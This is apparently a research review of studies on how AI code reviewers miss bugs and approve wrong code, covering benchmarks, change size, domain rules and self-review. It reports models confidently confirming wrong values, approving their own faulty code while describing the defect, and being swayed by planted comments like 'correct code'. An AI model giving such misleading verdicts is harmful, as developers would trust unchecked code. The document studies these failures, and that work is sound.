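The eight models missed a flaw 779 times. In 68% of these misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but described a different mechanism. It reported nothing in 22% and reported problems only in other files in 9%. In fewer than 2% of misses, the reviewer never opened a relevant file. These proportions varied by model. GLM 5.3 described the wrong mechanism in the right file in 93% of its misses, while GPT-5.6 Sol reported nothing in 35% of its.

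In one case, a nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, made a request keep a pointer to memory that curl releases when it closes the connection. All eight models reported a problem in that file. Four said that curl never released the memory, when the danger was that curl released it while the request still needed it. The three GPT models reported a logic bug. A developer who believed that the memory was never released would look for a missing release instead of an early one.

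Yang, Yang and colleagues conclude that most misses are misdiagnoses rather than oversights. The curl case fits, but the 68% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The diff almost always includes a file that holds the flaw, so a reviewer who comments on anything in the change has a good chance of naming that file. When the same models reviewed versions with the flaw repaired, they still named a problem in one of those files in 92% of their nonempty reports. Many of the supposed misdiagnoses may therefore be comments about something else in the same file, and only about half named a function involved in the flaw.

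Whichever explanation is right, counting every comment in the right file as a detection would greatly overstate how many bugs these reviewers found. But on Farrag's short functions, rejections almost always included a correct explanation of the bug.

### Rules that the code does not state

Zietsman also tested code that is wrong only under the conventions of a particular field. In this second experiment, Claude again reviewed each of five functions five times. The functions' descriptions originally stated the conventions, so the reviewer only had to compare the code with the description. Zietsman then reworded the descriptions neutrally and ran the reviews again.

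Claude still found three of the five bugs every time, partly because the code contained clues. In the insurance function, for example, the fixed number 365 looked suspicious by itself. Claude found an error in a calculation of company shares in four of five reviews. It never found the error in a function that estimates interest rates between two known points. The code interpolated along a straight line, but the bond market's convention is to interpolate on a logarithmic scale. In all five reviews, Claude raised a concern about sorting but called the function correct.

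In a third experiment, four reviewers each reviewed another five functions, five times per function. Codex ran GPT-5.4, and Amazon Q used a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Rule broken | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
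| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity billing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Under the medical rule, a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis, and the reviewers missed the violation in all 20 reviews. In the aviation function, Zietsman had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30 and piston aircraft 30 instead of 45. Claude stated in all five reviews that the swapped values were the official rule. This is worse than not mentioning the values, because a developer might take it as confirmation that someone had checked them.

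Each experiment used five functions, all with planted bugs, so the percentages do not estimate error rates for any wider class of code. Repeating a review five times tests a model's consistency on that function but does not add new bugs. Small clues also strongly affected detection. Amazon Q found the gas-day bug in all five reviews before Zietsman removed an unused import, but in only two afterward.

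Zietsman argues that without a specification, a reviewer can only check code against itself, so models with similar training will miss the same bugs. The medical rule fits that argument. But the reviewers found other unstated rules every time, which suggests that a model can sometimes fill in the missing specification from its training. Relying on this is risky because nobody can tell in advance which rules a model has learned.

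### Does the category or the missing knowledge matter more?

In SecPRBench, average recall was 69.6% when a flaw's mechanism involved one file and 38.5% when it involved five or more. As a rough comparison, that 31-point gap is wider than the 22-point gap between memory-safety flaws and logic errors. The size of the change doesn't fully explain the gap, because recall still fell from 59.0% to 38.6% among changes that touched at least six files. Outside V8, recall fell from 70.3% to 51.6%, though only eight non-V8 flaws involved five or more files.

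The comparison is not quite fair, because one gap is between the two ends of a scale and the other is between two broad groups. The researchers also don't report recall for each class of bug at each number of files. If logic errors tend to involve more files, the two gaps partly measure the same thing.

Other studies suggest that the difficulty of a category varies. Among the large categories, the small models did best on null checks when they could see the whole function. But in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), models sorting real alarms from false ones at the technology company Tencent did worst on possible uses of a null value, because many cases depended on intricate conditions. They did best on division by zero, where the patterns were simpler. Sorting alarms is a different task from reviewing a change, but a reviewer has to follow the same conditions.

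Some apparent differences between bug categories really come from how much of the program the model could see. The "other or complex" bugs in Ilić Vulićević's study involved several interacting parts of a program, but the models saw only one function and may have failed because they lacked the information they needed. Pereira and colleagues used a model to discard defects that a reviewer could not infer from the code alone. Among the rest, GPT-5.2 found 35.9% of structural defects and 29.8% of interface defects at its best setting, while GPT-5-mini found 34.3% and 36.8%. The order reversed between models, as one would expect if context had caused much of the difference, although there were only 19 interface defects.

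The most direct evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who kept the bugs the same and varied the information they gave the reviewer. When they named the missing logic, Llama's catch rate rose from 7% to 100%. This evidence is limited because they supplied the answer along with the context. A better test would give reviewers the relevant rule or the affected caller's code without saying what was wrong.

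Reviewers are also more likely to miss less severe defects. At the same setting, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity defects in Pereira and colleagues' collection and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. Zheng and colleagues also found higher detection rates for major defects than for minor ones. They suggest that serious defects leave clearer signs in the code and the discussion.

The knowledge needed to spot a bug seems to predict whether reviewers miss it better than the bug's category does. Yang, He and colleagues found that reviewers were less likely to catch bugs that required reasoning beyond the immediate code. The reviewers they tested also did worse on a company's private code, with recall up to 25.5% lower, partly because more of the bugs there could not be inferred from the change. A model may have learned an obscure aviation or shipping rule from public documents, but it can't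 know a rule that exists only in a company's internal policy unless someone includes that policy in the review.

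## Does detection fall as programs and changes get longer?

Reviewers do much worse on patches to large projects than on short functions. Length may explain the gap, but it can mean the size of the function under review, the number of lines and files a change touches, or the distance between the change and the code that makes it wrong.

Bugs in longer changes aren't always harder to detect. The faulty curl change was only nine lines long, but the danger depended on when curl releases memory. A programmer who renames a variable throughout a project might change 2,000 lines and misspell the name once, and anyone who reads that line can see the bug.

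### How CRBugBench collects its bugs

The largest study of change size is by Yang, He and colleagues. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private code.

They began with the most popular GitHub projects in five languages (counting JavaScript and TypeScript as one) and kept the active ones with more than 2,000 pull requests and 200 contributors. Then they chose one project per language from each of several fields, such as databases and games.

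Half of the open-source bugs come from review comments. The projects' pull requests contained about 1.4 million comment threads. The researchers used simple rules to remove comments that were very short, that developers had rejected, or that came from bots or the change's own author. They then sampled 90 of the remaining threads per project, spread across its history, and had a model discard any that did not describe a bug, such as remarks about naming. This left 865 of the 8,639 sampled threads. In these tasks, the reviewer gets the code as it stood when the person commented.

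The other half are bugs that people reported after the faulty change was merged. The researchers sampled up to 200 fixes per project and traced each one back to an earlier pull request. They kept at most 12 cases per project, preferring those where one earlier pull request accounted for most of the repaired lines. After they removed cases that blamed the wrong change or had vague reports, 689 remained. They then dropped tasks whose software would not build and sampled 500 of each kind. The median change in the open-source set adds or deletes 189 lines.

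Three models from different companies compare each finding with the known bug, and the majority decides whether it matches. The researchers marked 40 reviews themselves, and their agreement with the models was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main score is the share of known bugs that appear in a reviewer's first five findings.

### Recall over model generations

| Reviewer | Bugs people caught before merge | Bugs people found after merge | Mean findings per review (before / after) |
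|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 5.8 / 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.7 / 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.1 / 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 2.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 2.2 / 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 45.4% | 2.3 / 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.7% | 45.2% | 2.7 / 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 2.8 / 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 2.7 / 3.5 |
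| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.6 / 3.2 |

Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, averaged over the two kinds, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. OpenAI's large models improved more slowly, from 53.6% for GPT-5.4 to 57.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.6 came from longer reviews. Its lead falls from 24 percentage points to 6 if only the first finding counts. Opus 5 reported more than twice as many problems per review, and CRBugBench doesn't measure how many of the extra ones were real. Developers who read only the first finding would therefore notice much less improvement.

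A newer model can also miss bugs that an older one caught. This happened in up to 8.9% of cases across the pairs of models compared, but in at most 1.2% when the newer model was Opus 5.

### The drop on private code

The private tasks come from two repositories for online collaboration and productivity software. These repositories average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects. Yang, He and colleagues ran four of the strongest models on the private tasks.

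The reported drop of up to 25.5% probably means percentage points, because the paper also uses a percent sign for other point differences between recall rates. For example, it reports that a different prompt improves GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 5.3%, which is the average difference in points between the two sets of results. A reviewer that finds 71.9% of bugs would find 46.4% after a drop of 25.5 points, but 53.6% after a relative drop of 25.5%.

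The company's repositories are much larger than the open-source ones, but their bugs were also less often visible in the change itself (22.8% compared with 46.1%). Finding the rest required knowing the project, reading other files or running a test. Adjusting for this difference reduced the gap by 20%.

Yang, He and colleagues suggest that private repositories also require business knowledge that models never saw in training. The open-source results may be inflated because the tasks date from as early as 2015, so models may have trained on some of the later fixes. The researchers removed later history from each repository and restricted internet access, but they could not remove what a model had already learned.

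### What remains of the size effect

Large changes may also be more mixed or contain less visible bugs. To separate these influences, Yang, He and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature relates to the odds of finding the bug with the other features held fixed. They also adjusted for the model, the programming language, the date, whether people had found the bug before or after merging, and how many other files depended on the changed files or were needed by them.

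The last column below shows what each result would mean for a bug that a reviewer would otherwise have a 60% chance of finding.

| Feature | Odds of detection multiplied by | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Change larger by one standard deviation | 0.591 | 47% |
| Change includes one more kind of file, such as tests or configuration | 0.795 | 54% |
| Change fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.521 | 44% |
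| Bug affects usability instead of correct function | 0.454 | 41% |
| Bug is of high or critical severity | 1.906 | 74% |
| Bug is visible in the change | 2.621 | 80% |

The size effect remains clear after these adjustments. Size is on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20 changed lines to 200 counts the same as going from 200 to 2,000. An increase of two standard deviations on this scale would lower the 60% chance to about 34%.

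On these estimates, being able to see the bug in the change offsets the effect of an increase in size of about 1.8 standard deviations. A reviewer might therefore do as well on a large change with a visible bug as on a much smaller one whose bug depends on other files.

Other non-functional bugs, such as portability bugs, which appear when a program runs on a different system, may also be harder to find. The estimate for portability bugs was 0.523, similar to the estimate for usability bugs, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07).

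Repository size had no clear effect after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change. They suggest that a reviewer usually needs only the code near a change, however big the project is. That is plausible for the open-source projects in the regression, but the result is weak evidence about repositories with more than 30 times as many files.

These are associations, so they don't show that shrinking a given change would raise the chance of finding its bug by the same amount. A model labeled which bugs were visible in the change, and its agreement with people on a sample of labels was only moderately high (0.68). If bugs in large changes tend to be less visible and some of the labels are wrong, the estimate for change size will include part of the effect of visibility.

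### Large changes and scattered causes

The security study by Yang, Yang and colleagues is a useful check because they counted the files needed to understand each flaw separately from the files in the change. Of the 265 vulnerable changes, 106 included more than five files. All eight models found a smaller share of the flaws in those changes than in the others, although the difference was not statistically clear for GPT-5.6 Sol. Detection was only weakly linked to the number of changed lines.

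This may be partly because SecPRBench left out any change with more than 30 files or 2,000 changed lines, and a narrower range of sizes makes a size effect harder to see. Changes also differed in size between projects, so the size comparison partly reflects which projects were hard.

The paper's average recall rates can be arranged to compare the size of the change with the spread of the cause:

| Files in the change | Cause in one file | Cause spread over more files |
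|---|---|---|
| Two to five | 76.5% | 55.1% (two or more files) |
| Six or more | 59.0% | 38.6% (five or more files) |

When the cause involved only one file, recall was 17.5 points lower for the larger changes. Among changes of two to five files, recall was 21.4 points lower when the cause involved more than one file. Both the size of the change and the number of files involved in the cause seem to matter. The two columns on the right are not perfectly comparable, because the paper splits the larger changes at five files instead of two. None of these figures is adjusted for the project or the kind of flaw.

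Spread is also an imperfect measure of distance. Some of the files that explain a flaw are usually in the change, where a reviewer may see them without searching. But the decisive code is sometimes in an unchanged file, as with the Wasmtime flaw. In both cases, the reviewer has to connect facts from several places.

The models typically wrote more when reviewing larger changes, and more when they missed a flaw than when they found one, so they did not simply put less work into large changes.

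### Long functions and files

The evidence on long functions and files is older and comes from tasks other than deciding whether to approve code. *RepoDebug* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on debugging files in eight programming languages. A program had planted between one and four bugs in each file. The task was to detect whether the file contained a bug, choose its type from a list of 22, give the line numbers and correct the lines.

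The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse on longer files:

| Task | Under 500 tokens | 500 to 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Name the type of bug | 51.5% | 43.1% |
| Locate at least one bug | 20.7% | 13.5% |
| Locate every bug | 13.1% | 9.4% |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read, so even the files in the longer group are fairly short. Current models are much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

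The location scores also depend on the model counting lines correctly. In one Rust file with a bug on line 270, GPT-4o wrote out the corrected line but said it was line 485. Liu and colleagues scored that as a failure to locate the bug. Longer files make such miscounts more likely, even if the model has identified the problem. But miscounting can't explain the drop in accuracy at naming the type of bug, because that requires no line number.

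Java files in the test averaged 108 lines and C files averaged 517. Claude located at least one bug in 16.6% of the Java programs and 5.0% of the C programs. A comparison by length is therefore partly a comparison between languages. All 5,438 buggy programs also came from only 115 original files, so a few unusually hard files could affect a whole length group.

About 95% of these bugs made the program fail as soon as someone compiled or ran it, and more than half were syntax errors. The drop shows that an older model was worse at describing bugs in longer files, but a team's tools would have stopped most of these programs before review.

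*One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied whole functions from the Linux kernel. Its tool, BugStone, asks a model whether a function breaks a specific rule, for example that code must check whether a certain operation failed before using its result. With Llama 4, BugStone caught 85.8% of 770 known violations.

The researchers read the violations the model missed and attributed most of them to incomplete analysis, "especially for long code fragments". When a function had several ways of handling an error, or called the relevant operation several times, the model often checked only some of them, even when the prompt told it to go line by line. In a few other cases, the function did not contain enough information to determine whether there was a violation.

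This explanation makes sense, but the study gives no catch rates by length, and its rates for different rules don't clearly support it. BugStone caught 88.1% of violations of rules that required a check on one result. It caught 83.0% for rules about releasing a resource if a later step failed, which is consistent with extra paths through the code causing misses. But it caught 91.5% for rules that required a cleanup step in every error-handling path, which should also be hard to check. Those violations involved only three rules, so they may have been easy to catch for some other reason.

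A model told which rule to check also has a much simpler job than an ordinary reviewer. If it still misses some paths in a long function, a reviewer that must look for every kind of bug may well miss more. But BugStone used older models, and newer ones may check paths more thoroughly.

The Tencent study, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, covered 433 warnings from a tool that scans code for possible bugs without running it. The warnings that every method misjudged came from functions averaging 95.6 lines longer than those in the whole collection.

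The researchers took this as a sign that models have trouble with long contexts, but the same functions also had 21 more conditional statements on average. An extra 96 lines is very little text for models that can read many thousands, so the number of possible paths may matter more than length. A long function that performs simple steps in order could be easier to check than a short one full of nested conditions. The study doesn't separate the two effects. It also counts false alarms that a model classified as real bugs together with real bugs that it dismissed, and only the dismissals resemble false acceptance.

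None of these studies kept a bug the same and varied only the amount of code around it, so any fall in performance with length could come partly from differences in the bugs.

### When a missed bug is not the only bug

Lower recall on large changes doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer finds fewer bugs in them. Each task in CRBugBench and SecPRBench is scored on one known bug, but a long change is likely to contain more than one. If a reviewer reports both bugs in a small change and five of the ten bugs in a large one, it has found more bugs in the large change, but its chance of having found any particular bug is 50% instead of 100%.

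A limit on the number of findings makes this worse, because a longer change has more possible findings to fit within the same limit. CRBugBench's limit of five mattered mainly for Opus 5. Counting its first ten findings instead of five would have raised its recall by 6.4 points on bugs that people caught before merging and by 4.4 points on those they found later. For GPT-5.5, the gains would have been less than one point, since it usually reported only two or three problems. The standard prompt encouraged all the models to report only important findings, so a model could leave out a real bug even when it was well under the limit. That bug would count as missed even if the model had noticed it.

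Neither benchmark required reviewers to approve or reject changes, so neither shows whether false acceptance rises with size. It might even fall, because reviewers can find more to object to in a large change. A reviewer that rejects any change with a reported problem would then reject more large changes, including correct ones.

The way researchers find known bugs could also distort the size effect in either direction. People tend to review large changes less thoroughly, so the bugs they catch before merging may be the more obvious ones, which would make large changes look easier for models than they are. Tracing later fixes back to the change that introduced the bug could have the opposite effect, because a large cleanup touches many lines and is more likely to be blamed for a bug that was already there. The researchers' manual check found few invalid cases, so such mistakes probably don't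 explain the whole size effect.

Yang, He and colleagues recommend splitting unrelated edits into separate pull requests. This is sensible because recall was lower for larger changes and for more mixed ones. However, splitting a change whose parts depend on each other could make a bug harder to find. If one pull request changes what a number means and another changes the code that uses it, a reviewer who reads only one may miss the conflict.

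## Why does wrong code that reads well get approved?

Large changes and missing context explain some mistaken approvals, but reviewers also approve wrong code that is short and fully visible. Researchers have proposed that a reviewer may react to how the code looks, trust the author's description of what it does, or read it without running it. They have also proposed that a reviewer checking its own code may repeat the mistake it made when writing it. The Django patches suggest two more possible reasons. Reviewers often approved a patch after naming its defect, and one model did worse on issues whose official fix it remembered.

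Researchers can test whether comments and variable names affect a reviewer's verdict by changing them without changing what the program does. For most of the other causes, they have inferred what went wrong from finished reviews.

### Comments and names that change nothing

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested six models on programs submitted to a beginners' programming contest. In each of five languages, they picked 200 problems, with one correct and one wrong solution to each, and removed all the comments. They asked the models whether each program was correct, then made one change at a time, none of which affected what the program did, and asked again.

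The first row below gives the share of wrong Python programs that four of the models approved before any change. The other rows show how many percentage points each change raised or lowered that share.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 36.5% | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | +12.1 | +11.7 | +15.4 | +25.4 |
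| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | +7.7 | +11.7 | +11.7 | +1.6 |
| Comment implying an expert author | +2.3 | +3.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| One unused function added | −4.1 | +6.7 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Comment implying a beginner | −7.9 | −4.3 | −6.1 | −1.4 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | −19.4 | −13.0 | −4.8 | −9.5 |

The two-word comment "correct code" raised false acceptance the most, but it also made the models approve more of the correct programs. Llama's approval rate for correct programs rose from 49% to 83%. The comment made the models more lenient without always making them worse at telling good code from bad. Averaged over correct and wrong Python programs, Llama's accuracy rose from 66% to 71%, while GPT-4o's fell from 74% to 72%. In a review gate, however, Llama's leniency is a problem because its approval becomes weaker evidence that a program is correct. Its approval multiplied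 the odds that a program was correct by 3.0 without the comment and by 2.0 with it.

Comments that misdescribed the task, by contrast, led GPT-4o to approve far fewer wrong programs, but its approval rate for correct programs also fell by 24 percentage points. These comments contradicted the requirement, so a reviewer that believed them had a reason to reject the code. A comment that falsely claims the code meets the requirement is more likely to lead to a wrong approval.

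Three of the four models approved 8 to 12 percentage points more of the wrong programs when variables were given names like `zhVMfD`, which make a program harder for a person to follow. This doesn't fit the idea that models approve code because it reads well. In a follow-up, one-letter names made Gemini slightly stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Large amounts of padding had a similar effect. With eight unused functions added, Gemini approved 53% of the wrong Python programs.

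Moon and colleagues suggest that models take long names as a sign of sophistication. Models may also approve obscure or padded code because it is harder to check and they tend to approve when they can't find a fault. Either way, the features that lead a model to approve code may not be the ones that make it pleasant for a person to read.

Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment from 11.7 points to 6.7. It also made the model reject many more correct programs, even when the researchers had not altered them, so the model accepted fewer wrong programs partly because it was stricter overall.

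These models are all old, and they approved between a sixth and a third or more of the wrong programs even when the programs were unaltered. Jiang and colleagues also found that variable names and misleading comments affected all 26 models they tested, including some that reason at length, but newer models have since overtaken those too. A more basic doubt is that programmers seldom write "correct code" above a function. Nobody in these studies took a wrong program that a model had written fluently, made it clumsier, and checked whether reviewers then caught the bug. The experiments show that presentation can change a verdict, but they don't show how many ordinary false acceptances it causes.

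### A one-line note beside the code

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) took pairs of programs from Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, one correct and one wrong, and asked a model which was better. They left the code unchanged but added a short description of it to the prompt. In one description, they wrote that the first program "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" and that the second used a hesitant one. In another, they called the first program a refined revision and the second the original draft.

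The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so the first program was correct in half of the trials. A model that ignored the notes would pick the first program equally often whatever the note said. Averaging the two orders for the code-writing tasks gives these rates:

| Note about the first program | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked it | Qwen3-4B picked it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 46% |
| Has a confident tone | 92% | 55% |
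| Is a refined revision | 85% | 56% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 77% | 50% |
| Is in a style 90% of developers prefer | 56% | 43% |
| Is long and highly detailed | 29% | 39% |

The notes almost entirely determined Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's choices. With the confident-tone note, it chose correctly 93% of the time when the correct program came first and 8% when it came second. Claims of popularity had little effect, and a note describing a program as long and detailed made both models less likely to choose it.

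The smaller effect on Qwen3-4B probably reflects its greater skill. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right only 53% of the time, little better than guessing, and gave the same answer to a repeated question only 59% of the time, so it had almost nothing besides the note to rely on. Qwen3-4B was right about 71% of the time without a note, and the notes affected it mainly where it struggled. The "refined" note moved its accuracy by about 3 points on easy problems and about 14 points on hard ones, up or down depending on which program was correct.

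This suggests that cues matter most when a reviewer can't work out the answer. If so, they would affect current models less on short functions and more on difficult patches. But two small models are weak evidence, and Moon and colleagues found that comments that misdescribed the code affected GPT-4o more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Some of the notes also carried information that a sensible reviewer might use. When the code is hard to judge, it is reasonable to favor a program described as the corrected version of the other. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict only 44% of the time, and the accuracy figures leave out the other 56%.

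The paper's results for an unspecified GPT model are hard to accept. On the code-writing tasks with the correct program first, GPT's overall accuracy is exactly 12.48 percentage points above Qwen3-4B's with no note and with each of the eleven notes. The gap is also constant on each of the other two tasks, though its size differs. Two models tested separately would not differ by a fixed amount in every condition. Until someone explains this, the GPT results should not count as evidence about stronger models, and the paper's other figures deserve some caution.

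### Taking the author's word

A pull request usually comes with a description of what it does, and its code often has comments. Yang, He and colleagues read 20 review tasks from CRBugBench to see how the reviewers had succeeded or failed, and in a few cases the descriptions or comments seemed to have misled the reviewers.

In one case, a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, contained a faulty condition, but a code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behavior. Every model endorsed the condition. In a case from Elasticsearch, a search engine, Claude Opus 5 assumed the defective line was correct even without a misleading description, and checked other parts of the same file against it.

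These cases are plausible examples of misplaced trust, but the researchers did not rerun the review without the Selenium comment. The models might have missed the bug anyway and then repeated the description because it was the easiest way to explain the code. Yang and colleagues also suggest that reviewers miss more bugs in pull requests that fix other bugs because they focus on whether the fix is plausible. This explanation is a guess, and other differences between fixes and new features could account for the statistical association.

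Two experiments tested more directly whether an author's claims affect reviewers, and neither found an effect. Li randomly varied whether a reviewer saw the coding agent's final message along with its patch. Li had predicted that the message would raise false acceptance, but found no average effect (all three adjusted p-values were 1.0). In *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) told two models that all the tests had passed. According to Farrag, this did not significantly affect the models' judgments.

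Neither result rules out a modest effect. A real effect can miss statistical significance in a small study, and Farrag's one-sentence account of the second experiment gives no effect size. Opposite effects on different patches can also cancel out in an average. Li cites work by Advani (2026) in which confident closing messages did mislead judges of agents.

Still, the randomized test is better evidence than a few cases researchers picked by reading. It also fits the Django results, where reviewers approved many wrong patches without any reassurance from the agent.

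The two kinds of evidence may be compatible because they involved different claims. "All tests passed" doesn't describe any particular line, so a reviewer still has to work out what the code does. The Selenium comment, placed beside the faulty condition, described what the condition was supposed to do, so a reviewer could rely on the comment instead of working it out. A specific false comment may therefore be more harmful than a general claim of success, but no experiment has compared the two in current models.

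### Reading code instead of running it

The reviewers in CRBugBench could run code but seldom did. Across ten models, reading files took up 39% of turns (a turn is one step in which the model acts and gets a result) and searching 36%. Running tests, builds or short scripts took up about 8%. That share was 9.7% for Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer, and 6.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most failures came after the reviewer had opened the right file. The study's six large frontier models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of their reviews and reported a problem in that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. A reviewer that had misread a line could sometimes have discovered its mistake by running the code.

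Opus 5 tested the code and found a few bugs that other models missed. One task involved a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos. Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on some of them. The code relied on finding a video ID in a livestream's page, but only two of the nine pages tested had one. In another task, Opus 5 installed a set of development tools and built a small test project to prove that a required file was missing from the finished program. Reading the diff would probably not have been enough to confirm either bug.

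But these numbers don't show that a lack of execution causes most misses. A reviewer can run a whole test suite in one turn and spend ten turns reading ten files, so spending a low share of turns on running code doesn't mean that it tested too little. Opus 5 also differed from the others in ways besides how often it ran code. Half of its reviews lasted beyond turn 35, compared with turn 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it reported more problems. Any of these differences could explain its higher recall.

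Which code a reviewer runs also matters. Farrag had a coding agent review short functions and found that when it ran a command, it usually tested its own rewritten version. Such a test can show that the rewrite works, but not whether the submitted code has the fault the agent reported. Reviewers who could run tests also still approved many of the wrong Django patches.

### Reviewing one's own mistakes

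A model that reviews its own code might approve it for reasons that would not affect another reviewer. It could favor its own style, or still lack the knowledge it lacked when it wrote the bug.

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had eleven models convert short Python 2 functions to Python 3. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2, which discards the remainder when dividing whole numbers, but 2.5 in Python 3. A model that leaves the division sign unchanged produces code that runs and looks right but returns a different answer.

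Twenty of the functions contained a trap of this general kind. Each model converted them under three prompts, for 660 attempts in all, and 262 of the conversions behaved differently from the original. The researchers then gave each model the old function and its own conversion, without mentioning who had written it, and asked whether the two behaved the same way. The models wrongly answered yes in 83 of the 262 cases (31.7%).

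Models differed widely around that average. Six approved none of their own errors (the paper's text gives five, but its table lists six). The other five approved 21%, 26%, 77%, 82% and 100%. Three models accounted for 70 of the 83 approvals, so the overall rate depends heavily on which models the researchers included.

The model that approved all 25 of its errors sometimes described the problem while denying it. In one review, it correctly explained that Python 2 and Python 3 divide whole numbers differently, then argued that the new code preserved the behavior because it used the same operator. All three reviews that Reddy and colleagues quote began with "yes" and then gave reasons. The model may have settled on a verdict first and then justified it. Some of Mahmud's hardware reviewers also gave a verdict first, but then reasoned to the opposite one.

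The study measures how often self-review fails, but it can't show that reviewing one's own code makes failure more likely, because no other model reviewed the same conversions. A different reviewer of similar ability might have approved as many wrong conversions, especially since the models tended to get the same functions wrong. The correlation between two models' error rates across the functions averaged 0.52 over all pairs.

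The zeros are hard to interpret too, because the results don't include how often each model rejected a correct conversion. A model that caught every error may have rejected almost everything. Reddy and colleagues also defined errors strictly. Dividing 4 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.0 in Python 3, and they counted that as a change in behavior. The difference can matter, for example when a program uses the result as a list index, but many reviewers would let it pass. When the researchers treated 2 and 2.0 as equal, the share of conversions with changed behavior fell from 39.7% to about 26.7%.

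### Preferring one's own code, or its style

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) made the comparison with other reviewers that the self-review study lacked. They asked models to choose the better of two short Python programs without telling them who wrote either. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had written one program and DeepSeek-V3 the other, Claude chose its own 75.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's program 63.4% of the time. The 11.8-point gap looks like a preference for one's own work.

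Claude chose its own programs 11.0 points more often than DeepSeek did. Better code doesn't explain the gap, which was 11.4 points among pairs where both programs passed the tests or both failed.

The researchers then removed comments, documentation and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects) from both programs and renamed the local variables `v0`, `v1` and so on. These changes didn't affect which programs passed the tests. On the rewritten pairs, Claude chose its own program 47.8% of the time and Gemini chose Claude's 48.9% of the time, so the preference had disappeared.

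Claude seems to have favored documented programs, and its own programs almost always had documentation. When only one of the two programs had a docstring (a description at the top of a function), Claude chose that program 84% of the time. When both programs came from other models, Gemini and DeepSeek, it still chose the documented one 76% of the time. The models had been instructed to judge correctness first and to disregard comments and formatting.

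The models were also poor at recognizing their own code. When shown one program and asked whether they had written it, they scored between 49% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 never answered yes in 1,668 tries. When shown two programs, the models mostly picked the longer or better-documented one as their own.

The evidence on self-preference is limited because only one of the four model pairings showed a clear preference to explain. After the rewriting, 72 of the Claude and DeepSeek pairs were identical, which left 184 to judge, so a preference of several points could have gone undetected. Most of the models were small or fast versions, and choosing between two programs is different from approving a wrong one. But the result undercuts the idea that a model approves its own bugs because it can identify the code as its own. The failures in the Python conversion study are easier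 to explain by missing knowledge, careless reasoning or a general tendency to answer yes.

### Is any of this deference?

Presentation has the clearest experimental support as a cause, although mostly in older or very small models. Only a few examples support the claim that reviewers rely too much on an author's description, and the two experiments on related claims found no effect. Reading code without running it is associated with missed bugs, but has not been shown to cause them. The failure rate of models reviewing their own code has been measured, but no comparison shows whether authorship contributes to it.

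None of this shows that models defer to other models, in the sense of approving code they would otherwise reject because another model wrote or endorsed it. In most of the studies, the reviewer didn't know that a model had written the code. Li's reviewers approved more of the failed patches from stronger agents, but Li did not tell them which agent had written each patch. It is therefore more likely that stronger agents make mistakes that are harder to see than that the reviewers deferred to them.

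Zhao and colleagues found that naming the model behind a program had little effect on the judge's choice. When a note credited the first program to "the well-known model AlphaCode2" and the second to an anonymous system, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first program about 5 points more often on code-writing tasks, and Qwen3-4B chose it about 1 point more often. When choosing between two test cases, Qwen3-4B chose the first one about 8 points less often with the same note. Crediting the first program to the judge's own model family changed either model's choices on code-writing tasks by less than 1 point.

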